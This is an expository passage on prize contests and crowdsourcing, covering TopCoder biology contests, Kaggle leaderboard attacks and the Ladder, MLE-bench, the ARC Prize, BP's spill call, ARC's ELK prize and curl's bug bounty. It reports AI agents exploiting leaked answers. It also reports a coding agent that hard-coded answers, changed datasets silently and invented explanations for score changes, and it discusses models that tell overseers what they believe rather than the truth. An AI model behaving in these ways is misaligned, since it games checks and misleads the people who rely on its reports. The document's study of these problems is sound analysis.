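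TopCoder also added each successful test case to the set it ran on everybody's code. People who had just spent over an hour on the problem, and had a reason to look for errors, thus improved the contest's verifier. Boudreau and colleagues checked whether bigger rooms scored lower simply because they contained more attackers. They repeated the analysis with scores from before the attacks and found nearly the same fall per added competitor, 4.68 points compared with 4.63 in the original analysis.

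This kind of checking depends on someone knowing the right output for any test case a rival might submit. TopCoder could know it because its staff had invented the problems, and the designer and an engineer had tried to solve each one under the same time limit. A seeker who posts an unsolved research problem often has no reference answer. A rival may still point out a flaw, but then someone has to judge whether the rival is right.

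### Turning an antibody problem into a string problem

Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, used TopCoder for a problem that researchers at Harvard Medical School had not solved to their satisfaction. B cells make antibodies, and each cell builds part of its antibody gene by joining three segments, one from each of three sets. Cells also add, delete and change letters of the genetic code, so fewer than 100 segments can lead to about 10³⁰ different molecules. To make sense of a sample, researchers have to work out which three segments went into each gene, and a typical sample contains around 100,000 sequences.

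Before opening the contest, the team rewrote the task without any biology. Contestants received 100,000 strings of letters. Each combined one string from each of three sets, A, B and C, with insertions and deletions at the joins and some letters changed. Contestants had to identify the three original strings for each one. The team also removed any requirement to use the field's usual methods.

The team then generated test data by computer, using the known antibody segments and the rates of insertion, deletion and mutation that earlier research had found in real antibodies. Because they had built the strings, they knew the correct answers. They prepared a public set for contestants to practise on and, as Netflix had done, separate private sets for live scoring and for deciding the winners. They took particular care to avoid accidental patterns in the data, because contestants would probably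 find and exploit them.

The scoring rule combined accuracy with speed. The aim was to process 100,000 sequences in 30 seconds or less on an ordinary desktop computer, at least as accurately as existing programs. Contestants knew the formula, and prizes depended only on it.

All this took a lot of expert work. Ramy Arnaout, a pathologist on the team, had already written a program called idAb for the same task, and TopCoder's staff helped to write the problem statement and build the test data. As with many of InnoCentive's problems, specialists had separated one step from a larger analysis before the contest opened. They had also defined its inputs and outputs and built a verifier.

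The contest ran for two weeks with a prize pool of $6,000. It drew 733 participants, of whom 122 submitted a total of 654 programs. Those 122 reported working an average of 22 hours each, so the prizes came to about $2.24 per hour. None of them was a computational biologist, and only five said they worked in the life sciences or in research and development.

| Program | Accuracy | Time for a million sequences |
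|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST, a general tool from the US National Institutes of Health | 72% | 15,623 seconds |
| idAb | 77% | 2,845 seconds |
| Best contest entries | 80% | 16 seconds |

*Results from Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues. The most accurate entries were not necessarily the fastest.*

Thirty entries were more accurate than MegaBLAST, and 16 were more accurate than idAb. Eight reached 80% accuracy, which was close to the maximum possible because mutations and deletions had destroyed the evidence in many of the remaining cases. The three fastest entries were nearly 1,000 times as fast as MegaBLAST and 178 times as fast as idAb.

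The comparison with idAb seems fairer, since Arnaout had written it for this problem and MegaBLAST is a general tool. The contest improved slightly on idAb's accuracy and hugely on its speed. That is still valuable because sequence data keeps growing, and a program that handles a million sequences in 16 seconds can handle over 200 million in an hour.

Three computer scientists later went through the submitted code and found ten basic techniques in various combinations. One used processor instructions that handle up to 16 characters at a time. MegaBLAST used four of the ten and idAb used three. Entries that combined more of them tended to score higher. As at InnoCentive, the contestants seem to have succeeded largely by applying methods already familiar in their own field.

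The contestants were outsiders to immunology, but the team had rewritten the problem as an ordinary string-processing task for a skilled programmer. This reduced the knowledge distance between the contestants and the problem. A seeker may therefore not need solvers who can work far outside their own field, if someone who understands both fields can translate the problem first.

### One contest with three sets of rules

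The antibody contest was also an experiment on sharing, in which the 733 participants competed in three separate groups under different rules (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015, *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*). Some of the 122 submitters could read one another's code, so not all of them were making independent attempts.

After people had signed up, the researchers ranked them by skill rating, took them three at a time, and randomly sent one of each three to each group. This gave three groups of about 244 people with similar skills:

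- In the secret group, people could see one another's scores but not their code. The top five shared $1,000 each week.
- In the open group, everyone could read every submission as soon as its author had sent it in. The top five shared $500 each week, and another $500 went to the people whose earlier code the top five said they had used.
- In the mixed group, code was secret for the first week and open for the second.

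| | Secret | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

*Results by group, from Boudreau and Lakhani. Scores are on a scale where the best in the whole contest is 100.*

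Fewer people took part in the open group, and its submitters sent in an average of 3.0 programs each, compared with 6.9 in the secret group. They also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 compared with 14.1. The average hours are hard to reconcile with the 22 hours reported for the whole contest, and only about 60% of submitters answered the question. Yet the open group produced by far the best program, from less than a third as many submissions.

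This appears to be because people built on one another's code. Of the 33 submitters in the open group, 30 read other people's submissions, about 34 each, and most of their scores rose together over the two weeks. In the secret group, scores went up and down with no common pattern. The open group's median was no better, though, so some of its members gained little from the code they could see.

Openness also seems to have reduced variety. The researchers counted each combination of the ten techniques as a separate approach, and the open group tried 30% fewer approaches. Some drop was to be expected with so few submissions. Better evidence is that two submissions picked at random had about a 15% chance of using the same approach in the open group, compared with 10% in the secret group.

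Boudreau and Lakhani also report that every submission in the open group used an approach with above-median "potential". This is weaker evidence, because they measured an approach's potential by the best score anyone achieved with it. The open group had the best scores, so an approach could have ranked highly partly because that group used it.

The main weakness of the experiment is that only one group worked under each set of rules. Members of the open group influenced one another, so one talented person who submitted early could have raised the scores of many others. A different random assignment might have put that person in the secret group, where nobody else would have benefited. The mixed group's results reduce this concern somewhat, since they fell between those of the other two groups on participation, submissions, approaches and best score. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the open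 group's better performance may not generalise to other problems.

This problem was especially suitable for sharing because people could improve a program in small steps and soon see from an automatic score whether a borrowed idea had worked. These conditions are close to those in Hong and Page's model of solvers working in relay. If the early leaders had been using an approach with limited room for improvement, open code might have led the others to get stuck on it too. The risk is probably greater without a reliable score, because people could copy an answer that merely looks good.

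The mixed rules may be a sensible compromise for a seeker who doesn't know which approach will win. The mixed group kept nearly all the participation and variety of the secret group, and had the highest median score. Terwiesch and Xu suggest another way to divide a contest into stages. Many solvers would do a little work in an open first round, and a few of the best would go on to a private second round. The finalists would then have a good chance of winning and so more reason to work hard.

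### Three more contests in biology

Blasco, Endres and colleagues (2019) describe three later contests on the same platform in *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions*. Again, most of the people they hoped to reach had little or no background in biology.

| Contest | Prizes | Length | Active competitors | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
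| Grouping similar antibodies | $8,500 | 10 days | 34 | 108,800 times less computing time |
| Estimating gene activity | $20,000 | 21 days | 85 | 50% better score |
| Searching a gene-activity database | $20,000 | 21 days | 33 | More than 60 times faster |

*Improvements over the scientists' existing programs, from Blasco and colleagues.*

In the antibody-grouping contest, the scientists' program compared every sequence with every other, which for 100,000 sequences means about 5 billion comparisons. The winner noticed that some families of antibodies never belong in the same group and that others always do. The winning program therefore sorted the sequences into rough groups first and made exact comparisons only within each group. A hundred rough groups of equal size would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of about a hundred. The scientists had posted the task whole, and the winner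 found a good way to split it up.

Some of the gains came from ordinary software engineering. The original antibody program was in Python, and the scientists found that a direct translation into C++, a faster language, ran about ten times as fast. In the database contest, the typical entry was 23 times as fast as the existing program, and Blasco and colleagues attribute about 70% of the speedup to using several processor cores at once. A laboratory could have gotten some of these improvements by hiring a good programmer, but it would have needed to know whom to hire.

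In the gene-activity contest, contestants had to improve estimates made by the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts. The institute measures about 1,000 genes directly and estimates the activity of roughly 11,000 others, which is much cheaper than measuring them all. More than 60% of contestants beat the existing method. Four of the top five entries estimated a sample's missing values from the most similar samples in the training data, and the other used a neural network. Using the best of the top methods for each gene improved the score by another 2%. The Netflix teams made a similar but larger gain by merging.

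The institute also hoped that better estimates would help it detect known links between drugs, genes and diseases. When the researchers tested the winning method on about 46,000 samples, they found no significant improvement in detection. The contest had not scored entries on how well they detected these links, so contestants had no reason to work on it. The new estimates were still useful for comparing the institute's data with data from elsewhere, and the institute released the winning code for that purpose.

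Blasco and colleagues say that such contests need an agreed measure of how good a solution is, because people from outside the field rely on constant feedback. Many problems in computational biology have no such measure. Speed is easy to score once the correct output is known, but a model of living cells may have many uses, and a single score may reflect only some of them.

Even with a good measure, the seeker still has work to do after the contest. Someone must check that the winning code is safe, that its author had the right to submit it, and that it works on cases outside the tests. A new statistical method also needs further study to find where it fails, which Blasco and colleagues compare to replicating another laboratory's methods. The scientists who posted the problem may not have the skills for these checks, and another contest could cover only some of them.

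## Kaggle: public rankings, hidden tests and AI entrants

The TopCoder biology contests worked because the scientists could score every entry automatically. Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine-learning contests since 2010, uses automatic scoring for prediction problems of all kinds. Its past contests offer evidence on how reliable an automatic score remains when thousands of people try to raise it, and on what happens when many of them use AI.

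### How a competition runs

The seeker supplies training data (examples with known answers) and a metric, Kaggle's name for a scoring rule. Solvers build a model from the training data and use it to predict the answers for the test data, a second set of examples whose answers they can't see. They upload a prediction for every test example, and can often do so up to five times a day.

Like Netflix with its quiz and test sets, Kaggle secretly divides the test data into two parts. Scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard during the contest. Scores on the other part form the private leaderboard, which decides the prizes.

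Kaggle's records listed 5,673 completed competitions by May 2024, according to *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). Excluding community competitions, which are vetted less rigorously, left 586.

### Two early wins by outsiders

In 2012 the drug company Merck asked Kaggle's entrants to predict how molecules would behave in 15 biological tests. A University of Toronto team led by George Dahl, a doctoral student in machine learning, won with neural networks. The team used no specialist knowledge of the biology and beat Merck's standard method by roughly 15% on the contest's metric. That year the Hewlett Foundation also ran a contest for software that would give school essays the same marks as human graders. The three winners included a particle physicist and an analyst from the US National Weather Service, and none came from educational testing.

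These cases support the outsider claim less than they seem to, because the sponsors had already reduced the problems to statistical prediction, which was much closer to the winners' own expertise. Merck had turned each molecule into a row of numbers, and the Hewlett Foundation had supplied thousands of marked essays. Rewriting the antibody problem had similarly brought it closer to the expertise of TopCoder's programmers.

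### How scores give away answers

Each score on the public leaderboard reveals a little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers that needs no model at all:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Throw away every list with a public score below 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining lists.

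By luck, each remaining list is right on slightly more than half of the public questions, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With k random lists and n public questions, the final list's expected public accuracy is roughly

Φ( √( k / (π × n) ) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With 500 lists and 4,000 public questions, that comes to about 58%. On the private questions the same list would still score about 50%, because none of the scores contained any information about them.

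Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 4,000 public and 8,000 private answers. It strongly inflated the public score, while the private score stayed near 50%. At five submissions a day, submitting 500 lists would take 100 days.

Few entrants guess at random, but a team that tries 200 versions of a real model and keeps the one that scores highest accidentally does something similar. This is usually called overfitting to the public examples. Kaggle limits it by restricting how often people can submit. It also rounds the scores, but only to about five decimal places. Stopping the random-guessing attack with 4,000 public answers would require rounding more coarsely than about 0.016.

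### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's alternative shows a team a new score only when the team has clearly beaten its own best:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, η.
2. When a team submits, the organiser calculates the error rate on the public test data.
3. If the error rate is below the team's best published one by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new figure, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. This becomes the team's best.
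4. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old figure.

Suppose η is 0.01 and a team's best error rate is 0.20. A submission with an error rate of 0.195 leaves the published score unchanged, so the team learns only that it has not improved enough. A submission with an error rate of 0.184 gets a published score of 0.18.

The Ladder works because error rates can't fall below zero. With steps of 0.01, a team can improve its published score only about a hundred times, however often it submits, so the leaderboard's history contains little information about the answers. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n public answers, the gap between the published score and the true one stays within a limit proportional to (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). Under Kaggle's ordinary rule, the random-guessing attack can create a gap proportional to √(k/n). With 4,000 public answers, going from 10 submissions to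 1,000 multiplies that gap by 10 but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 13%.

If η is too large, real progress doesn't show on the leaderboard, and if it is too small, lucky scores get through. Blum and Hardt therefore designed a second version that sets η automatically. It compares the new submission with the team's best one example by example, and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. This is roughly a significance test at the 15% level. They call it a heuristic because the test's usual assumptions fail once a team has seen earlier scores.

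They then applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The rankings barely changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten. That contest already had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest teams.

The protection is also weaker if one person enters under many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data an organiser needs for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

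### Little overfitting in 120 competitions

Overfitting to the public leaderboard seems to have been a smaller problem in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores generally rose together, even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions. If teams had been overfitting badly, private scores would have stalled while public scores kept rising.

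The most detailed results cover 34 contests that Kaggle scored by simple accuracy. In all but five, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within two percentage points, and public accuracy was higher about as often as private accuracy. In the contest with the largest gap, the organisers had not split the test data at random. Of the other four with larger gaps, three had very small test sets and one used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

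Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most closely fitted to the public data, but the effect was usually less than one percentage point. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Blum and Hardt had offered a possible explanation. A team that changes course only after a clear improvement is in effect applying the Ladder to itself.

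A gap too small to matter to the seeker can still decide who wins. In the photograph contest, Blum and Hardt took the ten submissions with the best public scores and compared the leader with the other nine on the private data. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that the leader differed significantly from only two of them. A hidden test of 8,400 photographs could therefore show that all ten entries were good without reliably identifying the best one.

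### Answers left in the data

Comparing public and private scores can't reveal a shortcut that works on both. OpenAI ran into this problem with MLE-bench, a benchmark that replays 75 past Kaggle competitions with AI agents as the entrants. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends, and in those cases Chan and colleagues made new tests by holding back part of the training data.

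The code repository for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* now lists four contests in which the files reveal the answers. One of them, Random Acts of Pizza, asks entrants to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded. The data include a field for the username of whoever gave the pizza, which makes a perfect score trivial. An extra log file does the same in a contest on locating smartphones. The repository also describes a subtler fault in a speech-recognition contest. The test was supposed to use new speakers, but some of the speakers in it also appear in the training data, so a model may do well partly by learning their voices.

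OpenAI has tools for catching agents that copy published code or write in the answers by hand. An agent that uses the pizza-giver's username is using data that came with the problem. It does neither of the things those tools look for, and it gets full marks under the scoring rule.

In April 2026 a system called Disarray led the benchmark with medals in 77.78% of contests, but OpenAI had marked its entry for known leakage. OpenAI adds this mark only when a system's developers report that it used leaked answers, so unmarked entries may have benefited from leaks too. The four contests with known leaks make up 5.3% of the benchmark, and Disarray was about 16 points ahead of the best unmarked entries, so those leaks alone can't explain its lead. The score doesn't show how much of the rest was due to skill.

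### AI agents in old contests

MLE-bench awards an agent a medal if its private score would have earned one against the original human entrants. Bronze requires a top 10% finish in contests with at least 1,000 teams and a top 40% finish in contests with fewer than 100.

The best system that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview model running inside AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompted it to write, run and improve code. Given 24 hours per contest, it won a medal in 16.9% of them. With eight attempts at each contest, the figure rose to 34.1%. The researchers calculated this by running the system 16 times on each contest and working out the chance that eight randomly chosen runs would include a medal. If only one of the 16 runs had won a medal, for example, that chance would be 50%.

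If eight independent attempts each had a 16.9% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 77% of the time. The actual figure was 34.1% because some contests were harder for the system than others. It won medals fairly reliably in some and almost never in many others, where extra attempts added little. To achieve 34.1% in practice, an entrant would also have to pick out the winning attempt without seeing the private scores.

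Starting afresh several times seemed to help more than running for longer. OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of contests with one 24-hour run, 11.8% with one 100-hour run, and 17.0% with six separate 24-hour runs. The six runs took 144 hours in total, so the comparison with the 100-hour run isn't quite fair.

Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Date | System | Underlying model | Hours per contest | Contests with a medal |
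|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 61.3% |
| 2026 | AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% |

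*Selected results on all 75 MLE-bench contests, leaving out entries marked for leakage.*

The last three results come from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*. Their own system ran once at each time limit, so the improvement from 70.7% to 76.0%, a difference of four medals, could be partly luck. The agents also have newer methods than their human competitors, some of whom entered more than ten years ago.

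Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs where 150 human teams tied with a perfect score of 1, so an agent that scores 0.99996 gets no medal.

Pro² Agent first lists what is likely to limit performance on a task, possible remedies, and its confidence in each. It then tests the remedies one at a time, keeps those that help, and updates the list. On the 22 easiest contests, its first complete solution won a medal 57.6% of the time. A simpler agent with the same underlying models, which just edited its code and checked the score, did so 12.1% of the time. Five versions into the search, the figures were 66.7% and 30.3%. At least on these tasks, analysing the problem beforehand therefore helped more than several extra attempts.

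### People and agents in live contests

People have also used AI agents to win medals in current competitions. In March 2026 one entrant took first place in Kaggle's Playground series, which is mainly for practice, with help from GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. Kaggle scored each entry by the chance that it would rank a customer who left as more likely to leave than one who stayed.

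NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*, the winner's own account, describes 850 experiments and more than 600,000 lines of generated code. The winner guided the AI through a routine that expert Kaggle competitors already used, which was to explore the data, build simple models of several kinds, improve the inputs to each, and then combine the results. The winner saved the predictions from every experiment, including the failures, in case combining them helped. The final entry stacked 150 of the 850 models in four levels, with higher levels learning from the predictions of those below.

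The Netflix Prize teams worked similarly, but here one person and three AI models did what had taken a coalition of teams. Much of the best-of-many search now took place inside a single entry. NVIDIA sells the processors that ran the experiments, and its article recommends the company's software, so it has an interest in presenting this way of working as a success. The account also can't show how well such an experienced competitor would have done without the agents.

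Lukyanenko's *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* gives a less favourable account of agents. His team came 93rd of more than 6,000 in a three-month contest on predicting the geology around oil and gas wells. He directed the work, and agents wrote essentially all of his code. They also made basic mistakes. Claude repeatedly tried to write in answers for the three example wells visible to entrants, although Kaggle would replace those wells with hidden ones for scoring. Agents changed datasets without telling him, let test information leak into training, and made up explanations for changes in the score.

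Kaggle's hidden wells would have exposed the written-in answers. But a team still needs someone who can tell whether its own tests are sound, because a leak in them can make a bad idea look good for weeks.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize, which Kaggle hosts, gives programs puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles used for scoring are secret. In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize used one set for the live rankings and another, scored only once after the contest closed, to decide the prizes.

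The 2025 winners, a team of NVIDIA researchers, scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles. According to NVIDIA, large reasoning models couldn't run within the contest's time limits, so the team used bigger models beforehand to make practice puzzles and trained a small model on them. During the test, the small model adjusted to each new puzzle's examples.

A year later, the winning score was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen achieved it under the team name Fields Model, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. The organisers announced the results on 4 December 2026. This contest and a new one called ARC-AGI-3 together drew 98,208 submissions from 8,466 teams, and the prizes came to nearly $1 million. Chen received about $450,000 of that, including awards for papers.

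ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without rules or a stated goal. Tufa Labs won the contest with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 Grand Prize went unclaimed. Outside the contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% under the organisers' standard setup. Contest entries had to run offline, so entrants could not send the games to a model like Astra.

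### Whether the attempts are still independent

Many of these entrants now use the same few models. Eight of the ten best results on MLE-bench's April 2026 leaderboard came from systems that used a version of Google's Gemini, alone or with other models. In June, *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) found the same concentration on the benchmark's 22 easiest contests. Apart from the paper's own system, every agent with a medal rate of at least 77% used Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or a mixture of models.

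Running the same system again can add very little. Chen and colleagues list ScienceFlow, an agent built on a DeepSeek model, with an average medal rate of 70.2%. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that at least one of the agent's three runs won a medal in 54 of the 75 contests, or 72%, and that no run did in the other 21. If these figures describe the same runs, as they appear to, taking the best of three runs instead of a single run raised the medal rate by less than two percentage points.

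Separate teams can also produce nearly the same entry. In June 2026, ARC Prize awarded prizes for the best ARC-AGI-3 entries up to then. The second- and third-placed teams both started from the organisers' template and replaced its model with Gemma-4-31B. Both gave the model pictures of the game and prompted it for the next moves. The third-placed team also built a way to generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run didn't use it. Tufa Labs, in first place, used a different model that wrote and ran its own code.

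Contest entries were already correlated years before language models could write them. In the photograph contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the 50 best submissions tended to fail on the same pictures. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the similar entries they saw came from people using the same standard software libraries. AI models may make entries even more alike because they also suggest which approach to try.

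The loss depends on how many different models the entrants use. Suppose a thousand teams enter, and half of the variance in quality comes from how well the underlying model suits the problem. If every team uses the same model, the best entry averages 2.29 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing the teams evenly among three models raises this to about 2.7, and among ten models to about 3.0, compared with 3.24 for a thousand independent entries. A contest could therefore recover much of the loss without a different model for each team.

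The software around a model can also make attempts differ. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with another setup than with the standard one, so the other setup must have succeeded in places where the standard one failed. Teams that use the same model but build different tools for it may still contribute something new.

A more unusual method can add even more to a combination. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a puzzle solver for ARC-AGI-2 that had no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. They combined it with the 2025 winning program, which had scored 24.03%, and reached 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. Two solvers with those scores would together solve about 34% of the puzzles if their successes were independent, and only 24% if the weaker one solved nothing new. The scores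 come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but the weaker solver seems to have succeeded mostly where the stronger one failed. The combination still scored far below Chen's 91.25%.

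## Open calls whose entries were hard to judge

Kaggle can run a contest with tens of thousands of submissions because a program scores each one. The oil company BP, the Alignment Research Center and the software project curl also invited answers from anyone, but people had to read and judge the entries. All three received plenty, and what they gained depended mainly on how much expert time they could spend on reviewing.

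### 123,000 ideas for the Deepwater Horizon spill

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and sank, and oil poured from the well on the sea floor until July. BP asked the public for ideas within a week of the explosion, according to Scientific American's *Tapping the crowd for technologies*. The call covered any way to stop the leak or clean up the oil. Machine Design's *BP's other problem* reported that by the end of June, 4,000 to 5,000 suggestions were arriving a day.

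NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, counts 123,000 ideas, of which 80,000 concerned the well and 43,000 the oil on the surface. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *BP's oil cleanup website raises 120,000 ideas* gives nearly the opposite split, but BP's own figures match NOAA's. The institution also reports that a BP team of 14 worked with the Coast Guard and put the ideas through four stages of evaluation. Cortez, the manager in charge of BP's spill-response technology, classifies all the ideas that reached the later stages as cleanup ideas.

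| Stage | Ideas | Share of cleanup ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 43,000 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 470 | 1.1% |
| Formally evaluated or field-tested | 100 | 0.23% |
| Recommended for use | 45 | 0.10% |
| Used during the spill | about 30 | 0.07% |

*BP's cleanup ideas, from the figures of Cortez and NOAA.*

BP used about one in every 1,400 cleanup ideas it received. The technologies that came through the programme included ways to burn oil at sea, skim it off the water and clean it out of sand (Cortez and Rowe, 2012, *BP Alternative Response Technologies Progressing Learnings*).

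UPI (2010) reported that a BP manager said less than 1% of the ideas had any value. That estimate came from the company that did the screening. If 14 people shared 4,500 suggestions a day, each would have had about a minute and a half per suggestion in an eight-hour shift. BP may well have used more staff for the first pass, and many ideas were presumably easy to reject. But these figures don't show how many good ideas the team rejected, because it tested only some of the ones it kept.

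Many of the rejected ideas were sensible but redundant. BP's engineers came up with the cap that stopped the leak, and Hunter Rowe, who helped vet the submissions, said that hundreds if not thousands of similar ideas had come from the public, according to Federal News Network. Someone still had to read each one to find out that it was redundant. One solver posted BP's standard rejection letter in an online forum thread, *Deep Water Horizon Oil Leak in the Gulf* (2010). BP wrote that the idea had already been considered or planned, was not feasible, or was not possible, but did not specify which, so solvers with sound ideas got the same reply as those with impossible ones.

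Testing was slow too. When BP had received 116,500 submissions, it was considering more than 300 for field tests but had tested or begun to evaluate only a little over 20. The organisers were still sorting 120,000 ideas for possible future use when they closed the call, according to the United States Government's *Suggestion site closure*. By then many of the ideas could no longer help with this spill.

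The federal government ran a parallel call and divided up the reviewing. It asked for submissions in five areas, and the Environmental Protection Agency took those on burning and on chemical and biological treatments, which its own experts sorted. So an overseer can split up the judging even when it posts the whole problem.

BP would have had less sorting to do if it had asked a narrower question. The organizations that posted problems on InnoCentive wrote detailed statements and paid for about one submission in 22. But BP could hardly have written such a statement in the first weeks, when it didn't know which way of stopping the leak would work.

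### A prize for getting an AI system to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that researches AI safety, asked a much narrower question. In early 2022 it offered prizes for methods of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

Suppose a model learns to predict what a security camera will show, and a thief replaces the camera's signal with fake footage in which nothing is wrong. To predict the footage well, the model may need to represent that someone has tampered with the camera, but it outputs only a picture of a quiet room. The owner therefore wants to train it to answer questions such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

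The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two things the model might learn from this training. One is *direct translation*, which converts the model's own picture of the world into human terms. The other is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that.

| Situation | Direct translation | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
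| No tampering | "No tampering" | "No tampering" |
| Tampering that people can detect | "Tampering" | "Tampering" |
| Tampering that people can't detect | "Tampering" | "No tampering" |

The owner can supply correct answers only for the first two rows, where both methods agree, so training on those answers does not favour the honest method. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a chatbot. If its trainers make no mistakes, training does not favour telling the truth over telling them what they believe.

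A seeker could stage tampering and score each proposed method on it, much as the antibody contest used artificial sequences with known answers. But ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, and staged tests cover only the kinds of tampering that people know how to stage.

ARC therefore judged proposals by trying to break them. A solver described a way to train the model, and ARC's researchers looked for a *counterexample*, a concrete way the world could be in which the training would fail. ARC published the difficult features it had already thought of, and these rule out several natural ideas:

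- Rewarding the simplest way of answering fails if translating the model's concepts into human ones is more complicated than simulating a person.
- Rewarding the fastest way of answering fails if translation takes more computation than simulating a person.
- Checking for tampering afterwards fails if the thief has replaced the camera's view so completely that no later check reveals anything wrong.

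A proposal won $5,000 if it handled all the existing counterexamples, forcing ARC to find a new one. It could win $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it. When several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample to them, which later entries also had to handle. ARC warned that its rules were not fully precise and that it would award the prizes at its own discretion.

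Publishing the counterexamples made entries easier to review. Solvers could check their own ideas before sending them in, and ARC could answer a weak proposal by pointing to the list. Finding a new counterexample still required an expert. ARC offered to comment on rough outlines but warned that it might run out of time if too many arrived.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from the first round, which ended in mid-January, and awarded $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest in February, it had received 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals earned money, a far higher share than at InnoCentive, but nobody had to solve the problem to be paid. The largest prize was well below the $50,000 maximum.

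ARC did not treat ELK as solved. It later called a different open problem central to its approach to ELK: how to formalise the presumption that things are independent until there is reason to think otherwise. ARC had also said from the start that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand ELK well enough to begin contributing, which a contest can do without producing a solution.

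Failing to find a counterexample to a proposal doesn't show that the proposal is right. ARC's goal was a method for which it couldn't think of any counterexample, so the standard depended on how good ARC was at thinking of them. Large numbers of entries make this problem worse. If all 197 proposals were flawed and the reviewers had a 1% chance of missing each flaw, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one flawed proposal survived. The judges could therefore mistake a method that merely satisfied them for one that worked, which is the problem the contest was about.

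### curl's bug bounty

The curl project maintains a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain it, so a security flaw can affect billions of devices. In April 2019 the project began a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine security vulnerability. This is an innovation contest with no deadline and no single winner, because the project wants every genuine report.

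The bounty worked well for several years. By January 2024, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, had counted 415 reports. Of these, 64 (15%) identified real vulnerabilities and 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The rest were worthless but usually easy to recognise.

A report from December 2023 described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times and found no problem, then questioned the sender, who kept making things up in reply. He closed the report that afternoon, suspecting that a language model had written the replies.

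In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the security reports sent to curl that year were "AI slop", plausible text that described no real flaw. About 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four of the security team's seven members reviewed each report, spending half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl. At that rate, the team would have spent 10 to 80 person-hours on review per genuine vulnerability when 15% of reports were genuine, and 30 to 240 when 5% were.

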